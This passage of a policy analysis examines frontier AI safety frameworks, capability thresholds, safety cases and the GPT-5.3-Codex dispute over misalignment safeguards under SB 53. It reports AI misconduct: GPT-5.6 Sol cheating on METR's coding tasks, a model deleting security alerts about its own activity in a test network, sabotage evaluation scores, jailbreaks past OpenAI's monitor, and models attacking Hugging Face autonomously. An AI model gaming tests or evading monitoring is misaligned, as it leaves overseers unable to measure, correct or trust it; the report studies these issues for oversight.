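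Two other revisions changed thresholds. The first concerned new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Until May, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" teams such as moderately resourced groups of experts to make them. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in its April report on Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. Anthropic added that a literal reading did not capture the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Under the May revision, a model crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

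The new text probably describes the danger better. But an outsider who had held Anthropic to the April text would have said that the company had crossed its own threshold.

The July revision concerned AI research. Under the April text, one way to meet the main test was for AI progress to run at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic now also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose that rate was 10 points a year on some index, that progress without AI would since have slowed to 5, and that AI has brought it back up to 10. This would meet the April test, since 10 is twice 5, but the July test would require 20, twice the earlier rate. Anthropic reasonably argues that constant progress is not a sign of runaway acceleration.

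However, this threshold also determines which models count as "highly capable", and so when the commitments to delay can apply. Unless the Trust asks for one, a Risk Report must have an external review only if it covers such a model and Anthropic has redacted something important. Even after a rewrite meant to rely less on labels, Anthropic's strongest remaining duties depend on a label it assigns to its own models.

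### Safety cases

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

For Wren, the main claim might be that 40 engineers can use it for six months without it bringing down the network. The company could argue that Wren is unable to bring down the network, that it would not try, or that the barriers would stop it. Each argument needs its own evidence. Test scores might support the first, while the third would need trials in which testers try to get harmful actions past the barriers. The company should also state what would invalidate its case, such as a new permission or a failed barrier.

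A safety case could replace the label entirely. Every model would then need one, and what the company may do would depend on the strength of the argument. Or a safety case could supplement the label, so that a High or Critical label would require the company to make a case showing which safeguards are enough for that model and that use. Google DeepMind's framework already works roughly this second way.

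OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, applies the idea earlier, to the training run itself. That makes sense for agents that can do damage before they are released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an in-house model built for long tasks that failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI responded to the model's behavior by pausing access, building new tests, and adding monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

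A good safety case would specify, before a training run began, how much evidence of alignment the developer needed and of what kind. OpenAI's handling of its largest planned training run in August shows why this matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as waiting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. Wanting more evidence is reasonable, but no one can say whether OpenAI waited long enough unless it also specifies what evidence it needed.

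OpenAI has kept its High and Critical labels, so for now its safety cases are best understood as a supplement.

### Losing the fixed point

Case-by-case judgement makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company has broken its promise. It is easy to prove that a promised monitor is missing, but a company that promised only a strong argument for safety can claim that whatever argument it gives is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

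Anthropic's policy still has some fixed requirements, but most of them concern documentation. Anyone can tell whether a Risk Report is late, but it is much harder to tell whether the safeguards it describes are too weak. The policy also lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards it has described, as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. California might not be able to enforce any of this under SB 53, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate document for its legal obligations.

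Defenders of case-by-case judgement can reply that many labels never set a fixed requirement, so there is none to lose. OpenAI's duty to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse sets no fixed requirement, but its more specific security controls do.

Several proposals combine a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgement. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cybersecurity. Any model that can complete the simulated network attack with a fixed amount of computing power would get extra safeguards, but the company would still judge case by case whether and how to release it. The amount is fixed because models succeed more often when they can use more computing power. To avoid acting on a fluke, the proposal requires a statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero. That precaution does nothing, because with the chosen method a single success in any number of attempts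 puts the bound above zero. Requiring, say, three successes in twenty attempts would serve the purpose better.

In August, OpenAI required Astra to go through an alignment evaluation before wider in-house use, and relied on judgement to assess the result. An outsider with access to the records could check whether and when the evaluation took place, even if they disagreed about how to interpret the result.

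Anthropic prefers to have third parties decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation. The company would then no longer judge its own argument, but the third parties would need expertise that regulators and auditors are short of.

The simplest combination is a fixed minimum for each label, plus a safety case that can only add to it. Heron and Wren would both need a tested filter and a published account of their safeguards, and the company would have to justify leaving out a second barrier for Heron. An outsider could tell if the company skipped the minimum without judging the whole safety case. The drawbacks are that the company must sometimes add a safeguard that a particular model does not need, and someone has to update the minimum when a safeguard stops working.

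## Whether anyone can establish that a threshold has been crossed

A fixed minimum for High models helps only if someone can tell which models are High. An attorney general has to prove that a model crossed the threshold, an auditor has to check whether it did, and an honest developer has to know when its own promise applies. If nobody can judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, the label depends on who assigns it.

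### Thresholds in words, tests in numbers

Frameworks describe most thresholds in words, while tests produce scores, so someone has to decide which scores meet a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains how the company did this for its High cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It then chose three tests for these skills: a set of hacking puzzles, a public collection of flaws in web applications, and simulated networks for the model to attack.

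OpenAI acknowledges that the puzzles follow scripted paths, that flaws in web applications matter less than flaws in operating systems, and that nobody defends the simulated networks. It therefore calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High label.

The tests can therefore rule out High capability when a model scores low, but they can't confirm it. They are most informative about models far below the threshold. When a model does well on all of them, OpenAI has to decide on some other basis whether it is High.

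Anthropic has already reached that point in AI research. It used to give models "rule-out" tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks. On one task it made a piece of code run 449 times as fast, and a 300-fold speedup was supposed to represent 40 hours of human work. Anthropic has stopped relying on these tasks, and its main evidence is now that its staff have used the model extensively and it does not seem close to replacing them. That impression may well be right, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a failed task.

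The result can also depend on how a test scores refusals, which don't show whether the model knew the answer. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory know-how, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77%, just below the experts' 80%, but it scores higher than the experts if refusals count as correct. On another test, about creating biological threats, it refused every question.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

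METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, had a worse scoring problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

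Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
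| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

It is hard to say which row is right. When a model cheats, METR learns that the model can find a shortcut, but not whether it could have done the task honestly. The usual rule assumes it could not, which may underrate the model. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. For a cybersecurity threshold, the cheating itself might be useful evidence, since some of it was a kind of hacking.

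METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The previous November, it had estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a wide but usable interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI provided, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is probably correct, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. Even a precise measurement would not have established whether Sol met the threshold, because OpenAI does not define the threshold in hours.

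METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the lower thresholds concern how much a model helps non-experts. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which it now calls CB-1, is met when a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. The obvious test is to give the model to one group and not to another, then compare how many people in each can do the work.

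*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and were given goals but no instructions. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic code.

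Only four people with models finished it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, and more of its members succeeded on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

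The interval ranges from the model making novices less successful to it more than doubling their success. Anthropic's threshold does not include a number to compare this with, so readers can disagree about whether the result counts as significant help.

A bigger trial would narrow the interval. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. This would mean having more than three times as many people work in a laboratory for two months.

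The trial also doesn't measure the worst case. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, and a more skilled user might have got more help from the model. On the other hand, models of that period already scored higher than experts on written biology tests, so those tests probably overstate how much a novice can do with a model in the lab.

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial. Anthropic had put it under ASL-3 a month before the trial started, and the results came out almost nine months after that decision. The results neither confirm nor refute the label, and no company would hold a model back that long to wait for them.

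### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers both full replacement of its research staff and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. As evidence of acceleration, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports no such doubling.

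Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Different measures can also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive, while Anthropic put the overall acceleration below two times. Both could be true, since writing code faster does not make a long experiment finish sooner. METR suspects the staff's estimates were too high, but it didn't assess how Anthropic converts productivity gains into overall acceleration, and the determination depends on that conversion.

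The best public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Anthropic has estimated the older trend at about 13.6 points a year, so the interval covers more than nine months of progress at that rate. Comparisons between models may be more precise, because the models are scored on many of the same benchmarks. Even so, the index would probably be slow to show a doubling of the rate that had started a few months earlier.

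Recent models are above the old trend line. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview caused a single jump and progress has since continued at the old pace, but confirming this will take more models.

The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report omits many of the company's more direct measures. Anthropic admits that these measures lag, so it would struggle to detect very recent acceleration. It is also less confident than before that the risk is low, partly because it sees "early signs of potential acceleration".

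One newer test still provides evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not fully replace Anthropic's staff. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's past code, logs and messages and asks it to diagnose problems that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores lower. But Mythos 5.1 also scores slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic has the impression that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

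METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release, saw scores on 212 benchmarks, and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That supports Anthropic's determination, but METR noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. A company can choose to show outsiders more. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February Risk Report, Anthropic shared some unpublished results from its internal monitoring for acceleration.

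One way around the problem is to tie a duty to a question that is easier to answer. Anthropic ties its sabotage reports to whether a model exceeds Opus 4.5's capabilities, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". Comparing a new model with an old one is much simpler than deciding whether the new one could replace an entry-level researcher, but Anthropic may have to write reports on models that never come close to the threshold.

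### When to label without proof

A developer that can't establish a crossing still has to choose some safeguards. A precautionary label makes sense when:

chance of a crossing × harm of missing it > cost of needless safeguards

As a hypothetical example, suppose a set of filters costs $40 million, and leaving them off a model that has crossed the threshold would cause $2 billion in harm. The developer should apply the label if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 2%, because 2% of $2 billion is $40 million. At a 10% chance, the expected harm is $200 million, five times the cost of the filters.

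The break-even point moves a great deal with the circumstances. All the figures below are invented too:

| Situation | Harm of missing a crossing | Cost of safeguards | Label if the chance is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New filters | $2 billion | $40 million | 2% |
| Filters already built for an earlier model | $2 billion | $2 million | 0.1% |
| A three-month halt in development | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 75% |
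| New filters, but the developer counts only 1% of the harm | $20 million | $40 million | Never |

The second row helps explain why precautionary labels tend to stay. Once the filters exist, applying them to the next model takes little extra work, and developers have little reason to find out whether it needs them. Anthropic says that when the safeguards are in place, determining exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less consequential", and so it may discuss the question in less detail.

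A Critical label that halts development needs much stronger evidence than a High label that adds a filter, unless the harm at stake is correspondingly larger. The harm usually should be larger, since Critical describes more dangerous abilities.

The last row is a reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the developer. The developer pays for the safeguards, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. A developer that weighed only its own losses could therefore follow the rule and never assign a label.

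The rule also needs a probability, and "we cannot rule it out" could mean 2% or 60%.

### Three precautionary labels and what followed

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent was a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and run code on its own virtual computer. It came after Anthropic's ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4 and before OpenAI's Critical decision for GPT-6 Astra, both discussed earlier.

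| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | ASL-3, May 2025 | High in biology and chemistry, July 2025 | Critical in cybersecurity, suspected on 7 August 2026 and determined on 1 September |
| Safeguards | Real-time filters for weapons questions, a bug bounty, stronger protection of the model's weights | Training to refuse, always-on filters and monitors, action against abusive accounts | Stricter security during development, monitoring of all use with tools, rapid detection and containment |
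| Delay or restriction | Released the same day; the filters can also block legitimate researchers, who may seek an exemption | Released the same day; filters limit some biology questions | Pause in internal work that did not meet the new controls; release 27 days after the first announcement |
| Outside check | American and British government institutes tested the model before release | Britain's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards and found ways around them, which OpenAI said it fixed | OpenAI said it would work with government agencies on testing |
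| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Both companies had their safeguards ready on launch day, so neither biology label visibly delayed a release. Anthropic was ready partly because it had narrowed the security standard the week before. Anthropic credits the prospect of ASL-3 for its better filters, and that prospect may have mattered more than the label itself.

Both companies have since applied the safeguards to newer models without settling whether those models cross the threshold. Fourteen months after the first ASL-3 launch, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has CB-1 abilities. It treated Opus 5 as having them, again as a precaution, because Opus 5 was more capable than older models it had treated the same way. Four months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still "treating" GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology. The uncertainty is fine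 for safety as long as the filters work, but an attorney general could prove very little if a company later decided that the label had never been necessary.

Astra's label stopped being only a precaution after 25 days. OpenAI could satisfy itself that the model had crossed the threshold because in cybersecurity it can test the dangerous act itself, as it did when Astra attacked a browser and an operating system. Nobody can responsibly test whether a novice with a chatbot can build a biological weapon, so Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. A successful attack shows that a model has an ability, but an attack may fail only because the testers didn't try hard enough. The Critical threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, so OpenAI still had to judge how many were enough.

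A developer can sometimes establish that a threshold has been crossed, mostly when it can safely demonstrate the ability. An outsider who wanted to confirm this would need access to the model and permission to publish.

### Which way the doubt counts

When in doubt, both companies leaned towards applying a label in these cases, but they have also decided against one in others, sometimes doing both in the same document.

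Anthropic handles doubt in three ways in its assessment of Mythos 5.1. It can't be sure that the model has CB-1 abilities, so it treats that threshold as crossed. It has "some uncertainty" about CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but decides that the model has not crossed it, while still restricting biology more widely than it did for weaker models. It also decides that the model has not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, though it is less confident than before.

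OpenAI's November 2025 card follows a similar pattern. OpenAI labeled the model High in biology as a precaution. It did not label the model High in cybersecurity, though it found the model very capable there and expected others to cross the threshold soon.

The burden of safeguards could explain much of this. Both companies were already running biology filters, while a crossing in AI research would be far more burdensome for Anthropic because it could trigger the company's remaining commitments to delay. But it would be unfair to conclude that this burden alone decided the matter. Anthropic gives specific reasons for its CB-2 decision, including the model's weak original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch, and no expert who tested the model rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. OpenAI also applied the Critical label to Astra even though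 doing so was burdensome.

The CB-2 decision may protect the public about as well as a label would. But it binds Anthropic less, because Anthropic could lift the extra restrictions without reversing a determination.

Someone can agree with a developer's label and still distrust the process used to assign it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post on that model's safety assessment, thezvi thought ASL-3 was right for the model but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get reliable answers for Opus 5.

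A framework could remove the developer's choice of how to resolve uncertainty by requiring it to treat a threshold as crossed unless specified evidence rules that out. The developer would then have to name the evidence in advance and would bear the consequences when its tests stopped being informative. But the tests used to rule out thresholds are quickly becoming less informative. A developer without better tests might soon have to label almost every new model as having crossed the threshold, including many that are far less dangerous than the threshold describes, and halt work on some of them.

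## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute over what a High label requires

A developer that applies the stricter label when unsure of a model's capability must still work out what the label requires. OpenAI faced this question on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It added several safeguards against misuse by hackers. Its Preparedness Framework also links the High label to safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI argued that it did not need these safeguards because the framework requires them only for models that can work alone for long periods. Critics replied that the High label was enough to require them.

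### The release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the threshold on all three kinds of hacking test the company uses. Each earlier model had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex improved most on the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts at each, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI considers such scores necessary for High but not sufficient, so it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High. It applied the label because it could no longer rule High out. Results from outside tests were mixed. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported an average success rate of 86% on simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the model solved none of the problems in a separate set that required it to plan and carry out multistage attacks under realistic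 constraints.

The label affected how OpenAI released the model. Paying ChatGPT users got it immediately, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets other companies' software use a model automatically and at scale. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and tracked suspicious accounts. People who often used the model's riskier hacking abilities had to verify their identity to keep using them.

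The conversation monitor has two stages, and it catches a dangerous answer only if both stages do. A fast classifier first picks out content about cybersecurity, and a slower model then checks whether that content is dangerous. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. In a deliberately difficult test, the slower model caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught. At those rates, the monitor would catch about 0.90 × 0.888 = 80% of dangerous answers. The real figure may well be higher, since most conversations are easier to judge than those in the test.

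Testers found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that got past the slower model on every example they tried, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex anyway, partly because account checks could still catch someone who got past the monitor once.

### Three ways to read the framework

The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. For a High label in cybersecurity, the row contains roughly this:

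| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks |
| Associated risk | Cyberattacks become more numerous. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can get past OpenAI's own controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

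Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. It appears in the framework's risk column but not in its safeguards column.

OpenAI reads the safeguards in the last column as responses to the risks beside them. Safeguards against misalignment address the risk that a model escapes OpenAI's control, which the framework describes as arising together with long-range autonomy. By this reasoning, a model without that autonomy doesn't pose the risk, so it doesn't need the safeguards. The column's heading slightly supports OpenAI's reading, because it describes the safeguards as "risk-specific".

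OpenAI could also cite a second table, which covers abilities it is still researching. One possible response it lists for long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is also High or Critical in some domain. If a High rating in cybersecurity already triggered those safeguards, this entry would add little for cybersecurity. But it would still matter for a model that was High only in biology, so the critics' reading does not make it pointless.

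The critics read the safeguards column as the rule and the risk column as the reason for it. OpenAI wrote only one condition into the rule, large-scale internal use of the model, although it could have added autonomy as a second.

A third reading, between these two, is that every High cyber model in large-scale internal use needs a case for why misalignment will not lead to severe harm, but the case can be that the model lacks autonomy. This reading draws on an appendix where OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations showing that the model can't act on its own in the way the threat requires.

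The third reading fits the whole document best. The row for High in cybersecurity is the only one that refers to that appendix. OpenAI lists lack of autonomy as a way to make a case under the appendix, which it would have had almost no reason to do if models without long-range autonomy never needed one.

The readings differ in practice when nobody knows whether a model is autonomous. Suppose a shipping company writes in its manual that heavy cargo, in conjunction with high seas, can capsize a ship, and then requires crews to tie down heavy cargo. A captain expecting calm weather could reasonably think the rule served no purpose on that voyage. The company could answer that it wrote the rule for all heavy cargo because forecasts are often wrong. Under OpenAI's reading, the captain may rely on the forecast and leave the cargo loose. Under the critics' reading, the captain must tie it down whatever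 the forecast. Under the third reading, the captain may leave it loose only after showing that the forecast is good enough.

### The allegation and OpenAI's answer

Within days of the release, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by deploying a model labeled High without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group also argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

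Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of calling its plan's wording ambiguous after failing to follow the plan or amend it in time. He wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI had written in a system card note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson added that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

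Calvin goes too far in denying any ambiguity. In April 2025, when the framework was new, AI Lab Watch suggested in a footnote that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and concluded that "it's not clear". AI Lab Watch is a harsh critic of OpenAI and had no reason to invent a loophole for it. But the footnote shows that a careful reader could spot the problem ten months before the release, when OpenAI could have fixed it and no product was waiting on the fix.

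### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had neither robust evaluations nor a settled threshold for long-range autonomy. It used proxies, which test something easier to measure that tends to go with the ability. Its example was TerminalBench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A very poor score would be decent evidence that a model could not run a long operation alone, but a good score would not establish that it could, because the framework's definition also covers tricking people when an attack requires it.

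Other results in the card give some support to each side:

- The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still producing new findings on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- In one simulated network, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that collected security alerts, and deleted the alerts about its own activity. OpenAI had set it an attack to carry out, so this shows ability rather than an inclination to misbehave, but the framework's concern is precisely with models that can get past monitoring.
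- The model failed the hardest scenarios on evading defences. In Irregular's tests it often asked for hints or gave up when it had instructions to continue, which is poor behaviour for an autonomous attacker.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehaviour. It also gave the model an average of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. These were short tasks, so they say little about long operations.

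Apollo added that the gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of those. The model probably could not run a severe attack from start to finish on its own, but the evidence is too thin to establish this.

OpenAI was also inconsistent in how it handled uncertainty. It treated the model as having High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had applied the precautionary rule to both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of what a High label requires.

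The difference may have a practical reason. Safeguards for in-house use can slow down a company's own researchers, and OpenAI thought misuse was the more immediate danger. It had also been monitoring internal use for five months and thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed the model's actions after they happened. OpenAI conceded that this did not protect against harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which it argues that its safeguards are sufficient. The concession was candid, since the framework's appendix lists after-the-fact review as an example of a possible safeguard, and OpenAI could have tried to argue that its monitoring already met the duty.

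### What a court would have to decide

No court has interpreted a company's framework under SB 53. A court hearing this allegation would first have to accept that the Preparedness Framework is the one the statute requires OpenAI to follow. That is easier to argue for a February 2026 release than for later ones, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May.

OpenAI might then argue that a precautionary label does not trigger the duty, since nobody had shown that the model was High. This defence would be weak because OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", without distinguishing between proven and precautionary labels.

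The court would also need to know whether OpenAI's internal use of the model was "large-scale", a term the framework does not define. OpenAI said its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools, which suggests considerable use, but the state would probably need internal records to prove it.

Courts generally interpret a contract by what its words would mean to a reasonable reader, and give much less weight to what the writer privately intended. If the words remain unclear, courts may choose the meaning less favourable to whoever wrote them. The reasons for this approach apply fairly well to OpenAI's framework, even though it is not a contract. The public had no part in drafting it, and OpenAI could have made it clear with very little effort. Letting a company choose between two plausible readings after the fact would also give it an incentive to write vague promises.

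OpenAI's best reply is that SB 53 imposes penalties, and courts are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking a rule that did not give fair notice of what it required. That argument is less persuasive when the company wrote the rule itself, because the principle usually protects people from rules that somebody else wrote. A judge might still set a low penalty for an honest misreading.

Records from before the release could matter more than either argument. OpenAI's account of its intentions would be much more credible if its drafts from early 2025 showed that its staff always understood autonomy as a second condition. If the condition first appeared in the weeks before the launch, it would look like an excuse. There is no past practice to consult, because OpenAI had never released a model with this label.

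OpenAI calls the note in its system card a clarification of its framework. A clarification explains what a rule already meant without changing it. If the court agreed with OpenAI, the note would be evidence of what OpenAI meant, but weak evidence, because OpenAI published it on the day it needed that reading. If the court found that the note materially changed the framework, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, by 7 March. OpenAI left the April 2025 text in place, so it has good reason to insist that the note changed nothing.

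If OpenAI was already using the model widely in-house before 5 February, amending the rule that day could not have excused the earlier use, even if OpenAI had published the amendment properly. SB 53 had been in force since January.

**Who bears the burden.** The state normally has to prove that a company broke the law. What it would have to prove here depends almost entirely on the reading the court adopts, assuming that the model counts as High and that OpenAI used it on a large scale:

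| Reading | What the state must also show | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critics' | OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment were missing or below the framework's standard | Moderate: OpenAI conceded that its monitoring was inadequate, but could claim that something else was enough |
| Third | OpenAI had no adequate case that the model lacked autonomy or was otherwise safe | Moderate: OpenAI admits that it lacks robust tests, but could defend its proxies and expert judgement |
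| OpenAI's | The model had long-range autonomy | Very hard: nobody has an accepted test for it |

On OpenAI's reading, the lack of a good test protects the company, because the state would have to prove something that even OpenAI, with full access to the model, could not measure reliably. OpenAI would also have little reason to develop a better test, since a positive result would oblige it to apply the safeguards. On the third reading, the lack of a good test hurts OpenAI, because the company would need better evidence before it could claim that the safeguards were unnecessary.

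The state could still lose on the third reading, because the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, its appendix is illustrative, and the Safety Advisory Group did consider autonomy. A judge might accept the group's finding as reasonable, or might decide that a finding without a robust test cannot be sufficient. The state could at least ask the yes-or-no question of whether OpenAI had written a Safeguards Report for internal use.

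### What has happened since

When the allegation became public, the attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have acted publicly on the allegation by 1 December 2026, and no court has ruled on the disputed wording. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack does call OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The framework could therefore come up as evidence, but a court could decide both of the state's claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, without settling what a High label requires.

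OpenAI promised in February to make the wording more explicit, but the 2025 text still appears to stand. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not settle the matter either, because it lists no specific safeguards for the tiers of any risk it covers, including loss of control.

The same question came up again in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also treated as High in cybersecurity. Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face and reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). If he was right about the autonomy, OpenAI could no longer rely on the condition it had used in February.

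OpenAI could still dispute that the duty applies, because it covers only large-scale internal deployment. A hacking test might not qualify, and a small trial might not either, since OpenAI called another long-running model's internal use "limited" when it described that model's failures that month. It also said that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which is a good reason to have the safeguards before use becomes large-scale.

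OpenAI's newer monitoring rule for training and evaluations applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, so it doesn't require a judgment about autonomy.

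## How Boeing's hazard classification set the safeguards on the 737 MAX

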